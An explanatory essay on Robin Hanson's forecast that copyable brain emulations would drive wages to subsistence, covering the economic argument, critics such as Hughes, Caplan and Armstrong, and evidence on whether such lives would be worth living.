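# Whole brain emulations on subsistence wages: the moral case for and against

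## What brain emulations are and what the dispute is about

A brain emulation, or em, is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. Older texts call it an "upload". Nobody has made one. The economist Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that if ems ever become cheap to run, they will do most of the world's work, multiply into the billions or trillions, and earn little more than it costs to keep them running. Some people find that prospect horrifying. Others reply that an enormous number of people in such a world would be glad to be alive, and that this counts heavily in its favour.

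*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how someone might make an em. Neuroscientists would first need a good model of how each of the brain's small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) changes state as signals reach it. Technicians would then take a real brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and run models of all the units together on a computer. Hanson would count the result as a success if it responded to the same inputs with the same sort of outputs as the original brain, even if many details differed. He expected that a model that got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide, as would a good model with no connection to the world. But he thought even crude eyes and fingers might be enough for an em to find life worth living and do useful work.

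He compared the process with porting software, which means moving a program to a new language or machine. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it does its job, provided she understands the language of the original. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of its small units, so engineers could run a brain that composes legal arguments without knowing how it does so. Engineers who do not understand a program cannot redesign it much, so an em would have the memories, habits and attachments of the person whose brain they scanned. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) allows for only a limited set of "tweaks" to em minds. If he is right, ordinary words such as boredom, pride and exploitation should still apply to ems.

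An em differs from its original chiefly in that a computer can copy it, change its speed and back it up. A copy starts with the same memories as the em it came from, and then the two diverge. An employer with a thousand vacancies could therefore find one excellent worker and copy her a thousand times. Ems can also run at different speeds, and Hanson estimates that the cost of running one rises roughly in proportion to its speed. An em at a thousand times human speed would live through a year in just under nine hours. Backups would be cheap enough to make every five minutes of the em's own time, so an em that had an accident might lose a few minutes of memory instead of dying. Hanson also expects most ems to be temporary copies that do one short task and then end.

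### Pay and welfare

A subsistence wage is pay that just covers what a worker needs to keep existing and working. A farm labourer earns one if all their pay goes on food, a room and a usable pair of boots. An em would need mainly hardware, energy, cooling and communication. Hanson expects pay to fall close to subsistence level because employers could copy any capable worker willing to accept it. Such pay need not mean squalor. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), pointed out that a virtual world can supply penthouses and feasts from nothing, though ems on these wages might have little or no leisure to enjoy them.

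A life worth living contains more good than bad for the person who lives it. A woman with a bad back and a dull job may well have such a life if she also has a happy marriage and a garden she loves, even if few outsiders would swap places with her. Hanson used a slightly different test in 1994, in which an em deciding whether to allow a copy asks whether the copy would consider it better to have existed than not. The copy could be mistaken about its own life, as a person can, so the two tests could in principle give different answers.

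The neutral level is the level of welfare at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. A life would be at this level if its good and bad parts balanced like those of a long wait at an airport where the coffee and a decent novel just about make up for the hard seat. Any life above the neutral level, however slightly, is worth living. The claim that em lives would be worth living is therefore much weaker than the claim that they would be good by the standards of a comfortable person today, and the two are easily confused.

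The moral dispute needs the working assumption that ems are conscious and that their pleasures and pains are real, since none of this vocabulary applies to a machine that feels nothing. The economist Bryan Caplan questioned that assumption in Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, asking why mere simulations would be conscious at all. Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that he wrote of ems as "people" for readability and was making no philosophical claim. Caplan answered on Econlib (2016) that a book which spends so little time on biological humans makes sense only if ems are literally conscious. He seems right that the moral interest of the scenario depends on whether they are.

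### The two positions

Critics of this world object that people would be created to work and paid just enough to keep working. Most jobs would go to copies of about a thousand unusually productive individuals. People who wanted shorter hours or higher pay would rarely be copied, so they would shrink to a tiny share of the population. The critics take little comfort in the remaining workers' contentment, because competition would have selected them for it. The bioethicist James Hughes wrote of a "dismal, elitist utopia". Steven Poole, reviewing Hanson's *The Age of Em* for the Guardian, called its future "quite horrific for everyone involved". Hanson quoted that line in his Overcoming Bias post *Guardian on Age of Em*.

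The defenders begin with what ems' lives would be like. Hanson argues that poor ems need not suffer hunger, sickness, grime or physical pain, that they would spend their leisure in spectacularly beautiful surroundings, and that most of them would think it good to be an em. Nearly all humans also lived near subsistence until a few centuries ago, so anyone who dismisses em lives for that reason may have to dismiss most of their own ancestors' lives too. The defenders also appeal to the number of possible ems. Hanson calculated in 1994 that billions of small, fast ems could live and work in a single high-rise building. If their lives are worth living, a rule that keeps wages high by preventing most of them from existing causes a very large loss. This argument will appeal strongly to utilitarians who rank outcomes by total welfare.

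### From an essay to a book

Hanson's essay first appeared in *Extropy*, the magazine of a small movement of technological optimists. Most of it forecasts that human-level hardware will arrive before anyone can write human-level software, that ems will fill the gap, and that wages will fall while total wealth rises. Hanson also told readers to shift their assets away from wages and suggested that researchers help speed up the technology, because he thought a later transition would be more sudden and less equal.

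Hughes attacked the essay in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), and in 2006 he and Hanson argued about it on a mailing list. The transcript was published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes 2007). Hughes wanted redistribution from rich to poor, limits on copying, and a law reserving at least 30% of each em's processing time for its own enrichment. Hanson kept asking who the poor were. A single em might own almost nothing while belonging to the largest family of copies in the world, and a biological human might have a far higher income than an em but less to spare after paying the higher cost of staying alive. Hughes conceded that the problem was serious but never gave an answer that satisfied Hanson.

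Late in that exchange, the argument shifted from labour policy to population ethics. Hughes asked whether Hanson's scenario, read as a recommendation, amounted to the Repugnant Conclusion, the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Hanson replied that the conclusion had never seemed repugnant to him.

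Much of the discussion between about 2009 and 2015 took place on internet forums. Participants worried that a recession in an em economy would kill ems living at subsistence, as failed harvests once killed peasants. They also disagreed about how far an em's wish to go on living is evidence that its life is worth living. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reproduced Hanson's advice to people tempted to fight such a future. He asked them to look at it first from the point of view of its typical residents. If they still wanted to disown their descendants after that, he wrote, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

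*The Age of Em* came out in June 2016, with a revised edition two years later. In it Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and regulation is light, then uses standard results from economics and other fields to analyze topics as different as cooling pipes and marriage. *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, by Anders Sandberg, quotes a passage in which Hanson puts the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. If his key assumptions hold, though, Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of the ways things might go. Alexander admired the book and was frightened by where its logic might lead. Caplan published ten criticisms, Hanson answered them, and Caplan replied.

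### Forecast or advocacy

Hanson has said repeatedly that he is predicting, not recommending. He told Hughes that the 1994 essay was "mainly a positive, not a normative analysis" and that economists usually model the low-regulation case first because it is the simplest. He wrote to Caplan, "It isn't my job to make readers like the age of em". Caplan did not believe him and accused him on Econlib of a "motte-and-bailey", which means making a bold claim, retreating to a modest one when challenged, and later returning to the bold one.

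Caplan's complaint has some merit. The 1994 advice to speed things up is clearly a recommendation, and Hanson ends the book with an evaluation in which the em world "does well" by the utilitarian measure of how many creatures find their lives worth living. He also told Hughes that bringing such creatures into existence "should count as a moral good thing", but immediately added that this "need not be decisive" for policies to raise em wages. The full argument, that the number of worthwhile lives makes the em world preferable to the alternatives, was partly built by others from his premises. Hughes put a version of it to him as a question. The blog Bayesian Investor suggested that Hanson "might also be hinting" at a utilitarian case for increasing the number of happy ems, and said the idea deserved more detailed analysis than he had given it. A weakness in that case therefore does not necessarily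 weaken Hanson's forecast, which could be right even if the em world would be dreadful.

### Four objections in one

The hostile reaction mixes at least four claims, and a good answer to one of them may leave the others untouched.

The simplest objection is that em lives would be bad. Caplan holds that if ems are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he asks why the people who create ems would not use hunger, pain and the threat of sudden death to motivate them. This is mostly a prediction about incentives and psychology. It is also the objection that a utilitarian defender most needs to answer, because if the typical em's life falls below the neutral level, every additional copy lowers total welfare.

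The charge of slavery is separate from the question of whether an em's life is worth living, since a slave's life can be. It concerns control, specifically whether an em can quit, refuse to be copied, and keep others out of its mind. In his reply to Caplan, Hanson said he had been careful not to claim that ems would not be slaves, and had argued only that there is no good reason to expect most of them to be. Alexander fears that an employer could control a worker's reward centre, which he considers more abject than slavery.

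Even if ems are free and their lives are good, some would still say that creating a person for this kind of work wrongs her. Imagine a couple who have a child because the family shop needs another worker, and who raise the child to want nothing beyond the shop. The child grows up cheerful. Many people would feel that the parents did something wrong, but it is hard to say what the child lost, since otherwise the child would not have existed. Hughes held that only existing people have rights. On that view, nobody wrongs an em by declining to make it, but the question of what makers owe the ems they do make remains open.

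The remaining objection is that such a world would have lost what matters, whatever its residents felt about it. Alexander concedes that on utilitarian grounds it is hard to argue with an era in which everyone is happy to work eighteen hours a day. He still objects, on behalf of values he admits are provincial and arbitrary. Bostrom raises a similar worry in his essay "The Future of Human Evolution". The wiki entry *Economic Consequences of AGI* summarises it as the worry that leaner competitors would drive out beings that spend effort on culture and display, until nothing that people now care about was left. The ems' satisfaction with their lives cannot answer this kind of objection, because it is not made on their behalf.

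## Why copying would push wages down to subsistence

Wages in rich countries are high partly because workers are hard to make. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, observed that factories can make machines quickly but cannot make people, and that a worker with 1,000 machines produces little more than one with 500. If factories could also make a substitute for the worker, labor would no longer be scarce. In his 1994 essay, Hanson works through what would then happen to pay, using the example of a single worker.

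### The contract lawyer

Hanson considers an em who works as a contract lawyer and receives an offer from someone willing to pay for a copy of her. For simplicity, he assumes that she does not care either way about having more people like herself around. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. He thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. That would depend on whether its wages, plus any money it started with, covered some minimum standard of living.

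The copy would not need any starting money. It would already know contract law, so a lender could lend it the price of its hardware and collect repayments from its fees. If those fees were far enough above the copy's minimum, it might be glad to exist even with the debt. Even an em without savings could therefore multiply, as long as lenders expected its copies to find work.

The lawyer might enjoy the company of her copies but dislike competing with them for clients. However she weighed these, she would have a reservation wage, the lowest expected income at which she would agree to another copy. As long as contract lawyers earned more than that, she would keep agreeing, and each new copy would add to the supply of lawyers and lower their fees. Copying would stop when pay fell to her reservation wage.

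Hanson accepts that many ems, perhaps most, would refuse to reason this way, but their refusal would do little to hold wages up. If one human lawyer in ten thousand will work for very little, she can serve only a few clients, and other lawyers can go on charging what they charged before. An em with the same attitude could be copied enough times to serve every client in the market. Hanson assumes only a few such ems, enough that they could not conspire to keep pay high. He expects many of the original lawyers to lose their work even as the number of lawyers rises, and a large fraction of the profession to be copies of one person.

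He did not expect this to happen everywhere at once. Early ems would lack ordinary bodies, so janitors' jobs should be safe for longer than programmers'. A large family of copies might think too much alike to do well in creative trades. Most people also learn a job mainly by working beside others who know it, which takes time. But only the cost of training would protect a trade that no em had yet learned. If the trade paid more than what an em needs to subsist plus that cost, an em could borrow the money to train.

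### A small economy in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an economy has a fixed stock of land, buildings and machines, and that N equally good workers produce an output of 200 times the square root of N. Four times as many workers then produce only twice as much, because they share the same fixed stock. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker would add to output, which here is 100 divided by the square root of N. The owners of the fixed stock receive the rest. Running an em costs 2, including its hardware.

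| Workers | Wage | Output | Total wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 400 | 5 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

With one worker, the wage is 100, fifty times the 2 it costs to run an em. If no capable em will work for less than 10, copying stops at 100 workers. If one will accept 5, copying continues to 400. If one will work for just its running cost, copying continues to 2,500, where one more copy would add about 2 to output and cost 2 to run. By then the wage has fallen from 100 to 2, while output has risen from 200 to 10,000 and the owners' income from 100 to 5,000.

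Workers as a group still receive half of output, as they did at the start. That constant share follows from the square root and is not a forecast. Each worker is poor because 2,500 workers split that half, so pay can collapse while the economy booms.

### Where copying would stop

Hanson described two points at which copying might stop. It would reach a values limit if almost no capable, versatile em thought further copies worth making at the going wage, as in the rows for 100 and 400 workers. It would reach a subsistence limit if ems could not make ends meet on a lower wage, because a lower standard of living would reduce their productivity, and so their pay, by so much that they could not afford even that standard.

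He thinks that if people's values stayed as they are now, the values limit would come first, since few people who would make productive ems would be willing to work at subsistence. He expects selection to remove that limit, as ems whose traits lead to more copies come to make up most of the population. If the wage is 7, lenders will finance new copies of an em who accepts 5, while an em who insists on 10 will refuse to be copied. The new copies share that em's attitude to pay far more reliably than children share their parents', and they are ready to work at once. The average wage that ems demand can therefore fall a long way without any individual em changing her mind.

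Investors would speed this up by seeking out capable people with unusually low demands, who would be the most likely to repay their loans. Hanson also thought someone might try to change ems' values with crude modifications, or even torture, restarting from the same point until it worked. He did not advocate this, and suspected that people already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

Hanson's argument assumes that, among billions of humans, at least a few are both extremely able and content with very little, and that they would stay content through a long career. The first assumption seems likely, but the second is less clear. Hanson expected the later evolution of values to depend on how far people's values drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances.

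He expected selection over many rounds of copying to favour ems who earn the best long-term return on what they invest in copies, skills and leisure, so he did not expect ems to become as poor as possible. Ems who copied themselves too little would lose ground, and those who copied themselves wildly just because they liked having copies would grow numerous for a while and then fall behind in wealth and numbers. If an afternoon off improved a lawyer's work by more than it cost, ems who took it would do better. Ems would be most likely to lose luxuries that never earn back their cost.

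### Could quality or cartels keep pay up?

The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Caplan criticizes Hanson's book but accepts this argument for emulations. In *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he calls the Malthusian model a "colossal failure" for biological humans over the past few centuries, but says it finally applies once minds can be copied like software.

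Copying can push even a very productive em's wage down to subsistence. Good workers can earn more today because they are scarce, but a good em can be copied. Suppose, in the economy above, that one em does twice the work of an ordinary em for the same running cost of 2. If she is willing to work for that, copying continues until there are 5,000 of her, doing the work of 10,000 ordinary ems and earning 2 each. An ordinary em would then earn 1, too little to pay for her hardware, so the better worker's copies get almost all the jobs.

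Hanson reaches the same conclusion in a passage from *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes. He expects most of the extra pay for being smarter, healthier or prettier to disappear, though wages would still vary to cover the cost of training. Employers would also hire more of the workers who are expensive now, such as lawyers, and fewer janitors. A firm might still pay above the minimum if comfortable ems did better work, but Hanson's subsistence limit already accounts for the effect of living standards on productivity.

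Copy families are a more serious threat to the forecast. Hanson compared training an em with writing software, where the first copy is expensive and the rest are cheap, so the seller charges well above the cost of a copy to recover the investment. To keep its price up, a family might not let individual members decide how many copies to make. In the illustrative economy, a single family that supplied all the labour would do best to stop at 625 copies, which would give a wage of 4, twice the running cost. With two equal families, each choosing its own number of copies and taking the other's as given, the wage would fall to about 2.67, and with ten it would fall to about 2.11.

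Restricting copying could keep pay somewhat above subsistence in trades with few suppliers or long training, but even a handful of rivals would remove most of the gain. In the book, Hanson explicitly assumes that ems have not organised to avoid competing with each other. A government might enforce a limit that the families could not agree on themselves, although Hanson said in 2012 that only "very draconian intervention globally" could stop wages from falling.

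### Growth and scarce inputs

The example held equipment fixed, but ems would build more factories and machines. If equipment in that economy also grew 2,500-fold, and output doubled whenever workers and equipment both doubled, 2,500 workers would again earn 100 each. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers artificial general intelligence, which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He shows that wages can hold steady if all inputs to production grow together, but that they fall if an essential input such as land cannot grow.

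Better technology can offset the fall for a time. Barnett doubts it can do so forever, since productivity growth of even 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by a number with about 130 digits. He guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below what humans need to survive within the next 20 years, and a two in three chance within the next 100. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages under full automation may rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

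More equipment would not be enough to keep ems' wages far above their running costs. If an em earned 100 and cost 2 to run, another copy would be extremely profitable, and investors would keep financing copies until the gap closed. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* builds this into a standard growth model, in which investors move money between ordinary computers and machine workers until both give the same return. This ties wages to the price of computers. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) similarly finds that wages converge to what the computing needed to reproduce human work could have earned in its best other use.

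If computing were in very high demand, the cost of running an em could be high, and so could wages. An em would be no better off, because her whole wage would go on hardware, but a human who didn't need that hardware might live quite well on the same wage. The claim that em wages would settle near running costs is therefore better supported than the claim that those wages would be low by human standards.

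Caplan's main economic objection is to the assumption in Hanson's book that the economy would double every month. Hanson gives two reasons for it. First, some 3D printers can already print about half their own parts in three days, which suggests that factories could reproduce themselves in weeks or months. Second, growth sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming, and another jump of that size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month. On Bet On It, Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim" and listed obstacles such as zoning, natural resources and location. He said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate. In *Hanson's Predictions*, he allowed for a few extra percentage points of growth a year.

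Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that someone could have made the same argument against the jumps to farming and industry. In his view, obstacles would delay the start of the em era, and his book is mainly about what happens after people overcome them. He noted in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan seemed to accept that standard growth models can produce far faster growth once factories make substitutes for workers. Still, two past jumps are limited evidence for a doubling time of one month, and Hanson called them a weak clue. With deliberately cautious numbers, his growth model gives a doubling time of 18 months, compared with 16 years without machine intelligence.

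The wage forecast could hold without monthly doubling, since it requires only that the supply of ems grow faster than the demand for their work. Some of Caplan's bottlenecks would even make low wages more likely. A shortage of land for factories would lower wages by making each extra worker less useful, but a shortage of em hardware would keep ems few and human wages high.

Hanson (2023) repeated the forecast in *What If Cheap Emulations*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, predicting that ems would work long hours at subsistence wages. In 2026 he gave a talk on the subject at the institute's meeting in Puerto Rico, using the full title of his book.

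### Who gains and who loses among humans

A human who lives by selling her labour would have to compete with ems on wages. The wage of 2 that keeps an em running may not cover a human's food, let alone her rent, and for this reason human wages can fall below human subsistence in Hanson's growth model. Her income would then depend on what she owns. In the illustrative economy, a worker who owned nothing would see her income fall from 100 to 2. If she had owned 2% of the equipment, her total income would have been 102 both before and after. With 1% she would end up with 52, and with 10%, 502.

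In a post on Econlib (2011), Caplan agreed with Hanson that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike, but expected humans to live well on their land, capital and robots. He summed this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to Julian Simon, an economist who argued that population growth tends to make people richer. Several readers objected that most people own very little, and one added that competition for land would raise rents sharply. The objection seems right, because humans as a group could become enormously rich while those with only their labour to sell could not afford to live.

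In 1994, Hanson made the more conditional claim that most humans would gain if they held about the same proportion of each kind of wealth, including shares in firms that lend to ems, and if enough of the ems' wages went to repaying those loans. He suggested letting people exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, but accepted that many might not do so and might later demand that politicians fix their mistake. By 2012 he had also pointed out that an investment portfolio that doubled every week would soon be enough to live on, however small it was at the start. That outcome depends on growth rates that Caplan rejects. If growth were only a few percentage points a year faster, a small portfolio would stay small for decades. Portfolio growth at any rate would not help someone with no savings.

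Some human jobs might survive because customers value being served by a real person. In Hanson's growth model, if such jobs keep a constant share of total output, human wages rise along with the economy. Whether they keep that share depends on the tastes of the people and ems with money to spend. Hanson preferred taxing ems to compensate people who would otherwise lose out, rather than banning copying. He noted that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

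## Whether a life of work at subsistence pay would be worth living

Much of the harm poverty does to humans is physical, such as hunger, cold, bad teeth and untreated illness. Hanson expects even poor ems to live in comfort because they have no bodies to neglect. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, he accepted that they might still need to work many hours to survive.

Em poverty is therefore mostly a shortage of time. One participant doubted that the comforts would make up for this, arguing that freedom from hunger and cold brings a fixed benefit and that a beautiful room can give only so much pleasure. Another added that ems who cared about their surroundings enough to be distracted by them would lose out to ems who didn't.

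The first of these objections seems right as far as it goes. A life with neither pain nor anything good in it would be neutral. It would need something good to be worth living, and ems with little leisure would have to find most of that good in their work.

### Work as the good part of life

Hanson thinks many lives of work at subsistence pay would be worth living. People who love their trade would be obvious choices for investors seeking ems with low demands. In 1994 he predicted that most ems would value life "even when life is hard or short" once copying had shaped their values.

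He asked readers of Overcoming Bias a modest version of the question, which was whether the lives of the workaholics they knew were worth at least a tenth as much as typical human lives. Most people would probably say yes. One reader replied that it depends on whether workaholics enjoy the work or use it to cope with something else. A man who stays at the office until midnight because he loves the problem is enjoying his evening, but if he stays because he can't bear to be alone with his thoughts, the work may only be keeping him from something worse.

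Hanson's example of the first kind is Jiro Ono, who owns a tiny sushi restaurant in Tokyo. ITVS's page on the documentary *Jiro Dreams of Sushi* describes him as 85 and his restaurant as the first of its kind to earn three Michelin stars. In a transcript in Gapingvoid's *[NOT EXACTLY the Jiro ethos etc.]*, Ono says he does the same thing over and over, has never hated the job, does not feel like retiring, and feels "ecstatic all day".

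In a passage quoted by a reader on Overcoming Bias, Hanson adapts Ono's life to the em case. He asks readers to imagine that Ono is still the best at what he does but gives his sushi away, and that he has few luxuries but is warm, healthy and well fed. Hanson thinks being rich or poor probably makes little difference to Ono's quality of life, since Ono spends most of his time at work anyway.

The example shows that a long, narrow and repetitive working life can delight the person who lives it. It is weak evidence about ordinary workers, because the film-maker chose Ono for his devotion and left out the apprentices who hated the kitchen and quit. This selection matters less for ems, because employers would also choose whom to copy, and would need only a few people like Ono for each trade.

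Other features of his life would be harder to reproduce, such as owning the restaurant and having customers who call months ahead for a seat. Another Overcoming Bias reader suggested that workaholics work partly to raise their relative status, and asked how they would feel among billions of copies of themselves. An em surrounded by equally gifted copies could not take pride in being the best, though it could still take pride in good work.

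The devotion may also be different from happiness. The Japan Times' *Dedication on a plate in Jiro Dreams of Sushi* (2013) says that the true *shokunin*, or artisan, is far less interested in personal happiness than in the confidence that the craft will be a little better tomorrow. Ono says he is both dedicated and happy. An employer would pay only for the dedication, and the happiness might not come with it.

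### Wanting to live and living well

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong attacked this part of the case in an online post about ems that love life but are unhappy. Selection favours ems who want to live and will work for subsistence pay, but neither trait guarantees that they enjoy their lives.

Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think the typical human life in history was not worth living, and would prefer that those people had never existed. If so, Hanson argued, Armstrong would have to see people like himself as a rare exception, and would naturally be wary of descendants who lived more like his ancestors. Hanson suggested that Armstrong would want, above all, for change to stop, so that people very much like him stayed dominant.

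Armstrong did not accept the choice. He said he would have preferred his ancestors to be better off rather than more numerous. He also denied wanting a future full of people like himself. He would gladly accept a world without mathematicians, without men, or without himself or any copy of him, if that avoided the Malthusian scenario. He wanted more excitement, freedom and fun.

Hanson's reply makes Armstrong's view seem harder to accept but does not answer his argument. Someone can think the will to live is poor evidence of a good life and still believe, on other evidence, that most peasants had good lives. Peasants also differ from ems. They went hungry in bad years and buried many of their children, which ems would not. But they had families, feast days and slack months in winter, and no employer had chosen them from among billions for their output.

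How much evidence the wish to live provides depends on how the ems came to have it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all candidates for copying have good lives, and that 95% of those and 50% of the rest want to go on living. If employers copy only people who want to go on, about 66% of those they copy have good lives, compared with 50% of all candidates, which gives Hanson some support.

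He can conclude little more than that from the wish to live. After the filtering, every em will say it wants to live, whether ems are generally happy or miserable, so an observer can't tell from their answers which is true. Later rounds of copying could also undo the gain. If the unhappy third were slightly better workers, their copies would take most of the jobs.

In another online discussion, a participant suggested looking for stronger signs that ems' lives are worth living, such as whether they want more copies of themselves or want to run faster. A second participant asked what the opposite result would look like. The question seems fair, because ems who want copies will soon outnumber those who don't, however miserable they all are, so an observer would see the same thing whether their lives were good or bad. Better evidence would have to come from something that doesn't affect which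 ems get copied, such as what they say about their moods in private to someone with no power over their jobs.

Ordinary people, too, can want to go on living without judging that their lives have been good overall. A translator who joined the exchange about Armstrong's post could not say whether the good in 56 years of life had outweighed the bad, and would respond to a proposal to make another copy to live the same life with "Why on earth would you want to do that?" Yet the translator had no plans to die, and mentioned a sweet husband, a lovely cat and a holiday to look forward to. Another participant knew several people who thought their own lives not worth living but stayed alive to make the world better. Hanson's 1994 test, whether a copy would think it better to have existed, is therefore harder to pass than a test of whether the copy wants to go on living.

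#### Animals that want what they do not like

One participant recalled a more extreme case, in which scientists can make mice want brain stimulation even though it is painful. The recollection was vague, but research on rats and mice supports the main point. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their brains. Many people concluded that the current must feel wonderful.

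The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues later found ways to study how much an animal likes something separately from how hard it will work to get it. A rat licks its lips at a sweet taste and gapes at a bitter one, much as a human baby does. In 1991, Berridge and Elliot Valenstein stimulated rats' brains in a way that made them eat more, but the rats' faces did not show that they liked the food any better. In 2020, Berridge's group activated part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion and motivation, whenever rats approached a rod that gave electric shocks, and the rats kept going back to touch it.

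These experiments show that a creature can work for something it does not enjoy, but not that this happens often. The researchers needed electrodes or lasers to produce the effect, and the rats wanted a particular object, which is not the same as wanting to be alive. In people, the nearest common case is addiction, where someone may crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. For ems, the risk would come from deliberate changes. If a crude tweak made an em work compulsively without enjoying it, an employer might notice only the higher output and copy the altered em.

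### Would happy ems work better?

If copying favours productive workers, how happy ems are will depend largely on whether happiness helps them work. Nick Bostrom discusses this question in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* and warns readers against asking how they would feel about working all the time, because they are not the people an employer would choose.

Several of the considerations that *Superintelligence 18* lists from the chapter suggest that ems would be contented. Most people today say they are at least fairly happy, including many who work hard. Employers would probably select people with a taste for work. Ems would also escape injury and other common causes of misery. If a fairly cheerful disposition helped humans survive and reproduce, something like it might help ems compete.

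Bostrom doubts this last inference, because a mood that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit a software worker. He suggests that cheerfulness may have evolved partly as a signal, since a person in good spirits looks healthy, well connected and worth having as a friend. An employer who can inspect an em's record does not need this signal. Anxious workers might also concentrate better and make fewer mistakes than happy ones, whose minds might wander. He claims only that nobody can rule out gloomy ems working better.

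He also points out that owners might adjust their ems' moods directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. An em's mood would then be whatever its owner found most profitable. Its surroundings would reveal little about how it felt, and it might be wretched even in a virtual palace.

Participants in the online discussions disagreed about how easily anyone could make ems happier. One noted that making miserable workers a bit happier does not seem to make them less productive today, and expected researchers to test drug-like changes faster and more reliably on ems than on humans. Another replied that engineers who did not understand an em's mind would have no obvious way to make it happier. Both could be right, because an engineer could try a thousand small changes on copies of an em and keep whichever worked best without knowing why it worked.

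The difficulty is deciding what counts as working best. If the engineer looks for more output, happiness will remain only where it raises output or doesn't reduce it. Happiness may well help in jobs that need ingenuity or patience with clients, but the case is less clear for checking invoices. One Overcoming Bias reader thought that frightened ems might even outwork contented ones.

Bostrom seems right that nobody can yet say which mood would predominate among emulations, but this uncertainty is not evidence that their lives would be bad. The early candidates for emulation would be people who had done well in demanding jobs for years without breaking down, and many such people enjoy their work. It would be surprising if copying them once destroyed that enjoyment. The worry grows with each further round of copying and adjustment, as emulations become less like any people whose moods are familiar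 to us.

### What surveys of poor people show

Nobody can survey ems, so the nearest available evidence concerns humans with little money. In *What do poor people think about poverty?* (Our World in Data, 2017), Max Roser used surveys from 2006–2008 in which the polling company Gallup asked people in many countries about their standard of living. People in poorer countries were generally less satisfied with theirs. This does not support the idea that poverty is harmless to people who are used to it, and Roser concluded that the evidence gives no support to a romantic view of life on very little.

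That question was about living standards, and a farmer can complain about her leaking roof and still be very glad to be alive. Surveys of happiness come closer to measuring whether a life is worth living. Brookings' *Happy Peasants and Miserable Millionaires* describes the Easterlin paradox, the finding that average happiness did not rise as countries grew richer and, above a certain minimum income, had no clear link with income across countries. Later studies with Gallup data challenged this and found a log-linear relationship across countries, in which each doubling of income goes with about the same increase in reported happiness. Moving from $1,000 a year to $2,000 therefore goes with about as large a gain as moving from $20,000 to $40,000, and a drop from $32,000 to $1,000 reverses five doublings.

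Life satisfaction surveys don't establish the neutral level, above which a life is worth living. They often ask people to rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible. If the neutral level is 5, many people in a country with an average of 4 have lives that are not worth living, but if it is 2, most of them are doing reasonably well. The ratings are consistent with either level.

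People may also judge their lives against what they expect. According to Slate Star Codex's *Things Probably Matter* (2016), Germans in the ruins of Berlin in 1948 and Syrians in Aleppo could remember life before the war, saw their situation as abnormal and reported less happiness. But by the same reasoning, the post notes, many Chinese people who grew up poor should have found their country's later wealth wonderful. The post treats the slower pace of change in China as a doubtful explanation for why they apparently did not.

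If memories of better times do lower happiness, the first ems would be at risk of unhappiness. A lawyer who remembers weekends by the sea would wake up in a life without weekends. Her later copies would start with memories of an em's working life, and might report more happiness even if their days were no better.

#### Trading years of life against poverty

A survey reported in *For Shorter or Poorer* (Decerf, Sterck and Hoy, 2025), a Melbourne Institute working paper revised in March 2026, bears more directly on the neutral level. It questioned nearly 20,000 people online in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug would give them extra years, but in one version of the question its cost would keep them and their household below the national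 poverty line for the rest of their lives.

Suppose an ordinary year of life scores 100 and a year of being dead scores 0. A woman with ten years left who refuses the drug gets ten ordinary years, or 1,000 points. If the drug offers ten more years, accepting it means twenty years in poverty, so she should accept only if a poor year scores more than 50. If it offers thirty more years, accepting it means forty years in poverty, and the threshold falls to 25. By varying the number of extra years and recording who accepted, the researchers could estimate how much of a year's value people thought poverty would take away.

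They concluded that poverty takes away at least half the value of a year of life. A poor year would then score between 0 and 50 on the scale above, and they suggest 25 as a representative figure. The average answer to the poverty question implied a score of about 29. The median was about 5, which puts life in poverty barely above the neutral level for a typical respondent. Only 8% of respondents had no interest in a free drug that would extend their lives, but 53% had none if it meant living in poverty.

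This seems to weaken Hanson's case, and the true picture could be worse, because the method assumes that a poor year is never worse than being dead and so could not have detected lives below the neutral level. The answers also held up well under checks. Showing some respondents photographs of poor homes in their own country barely changed their answers.

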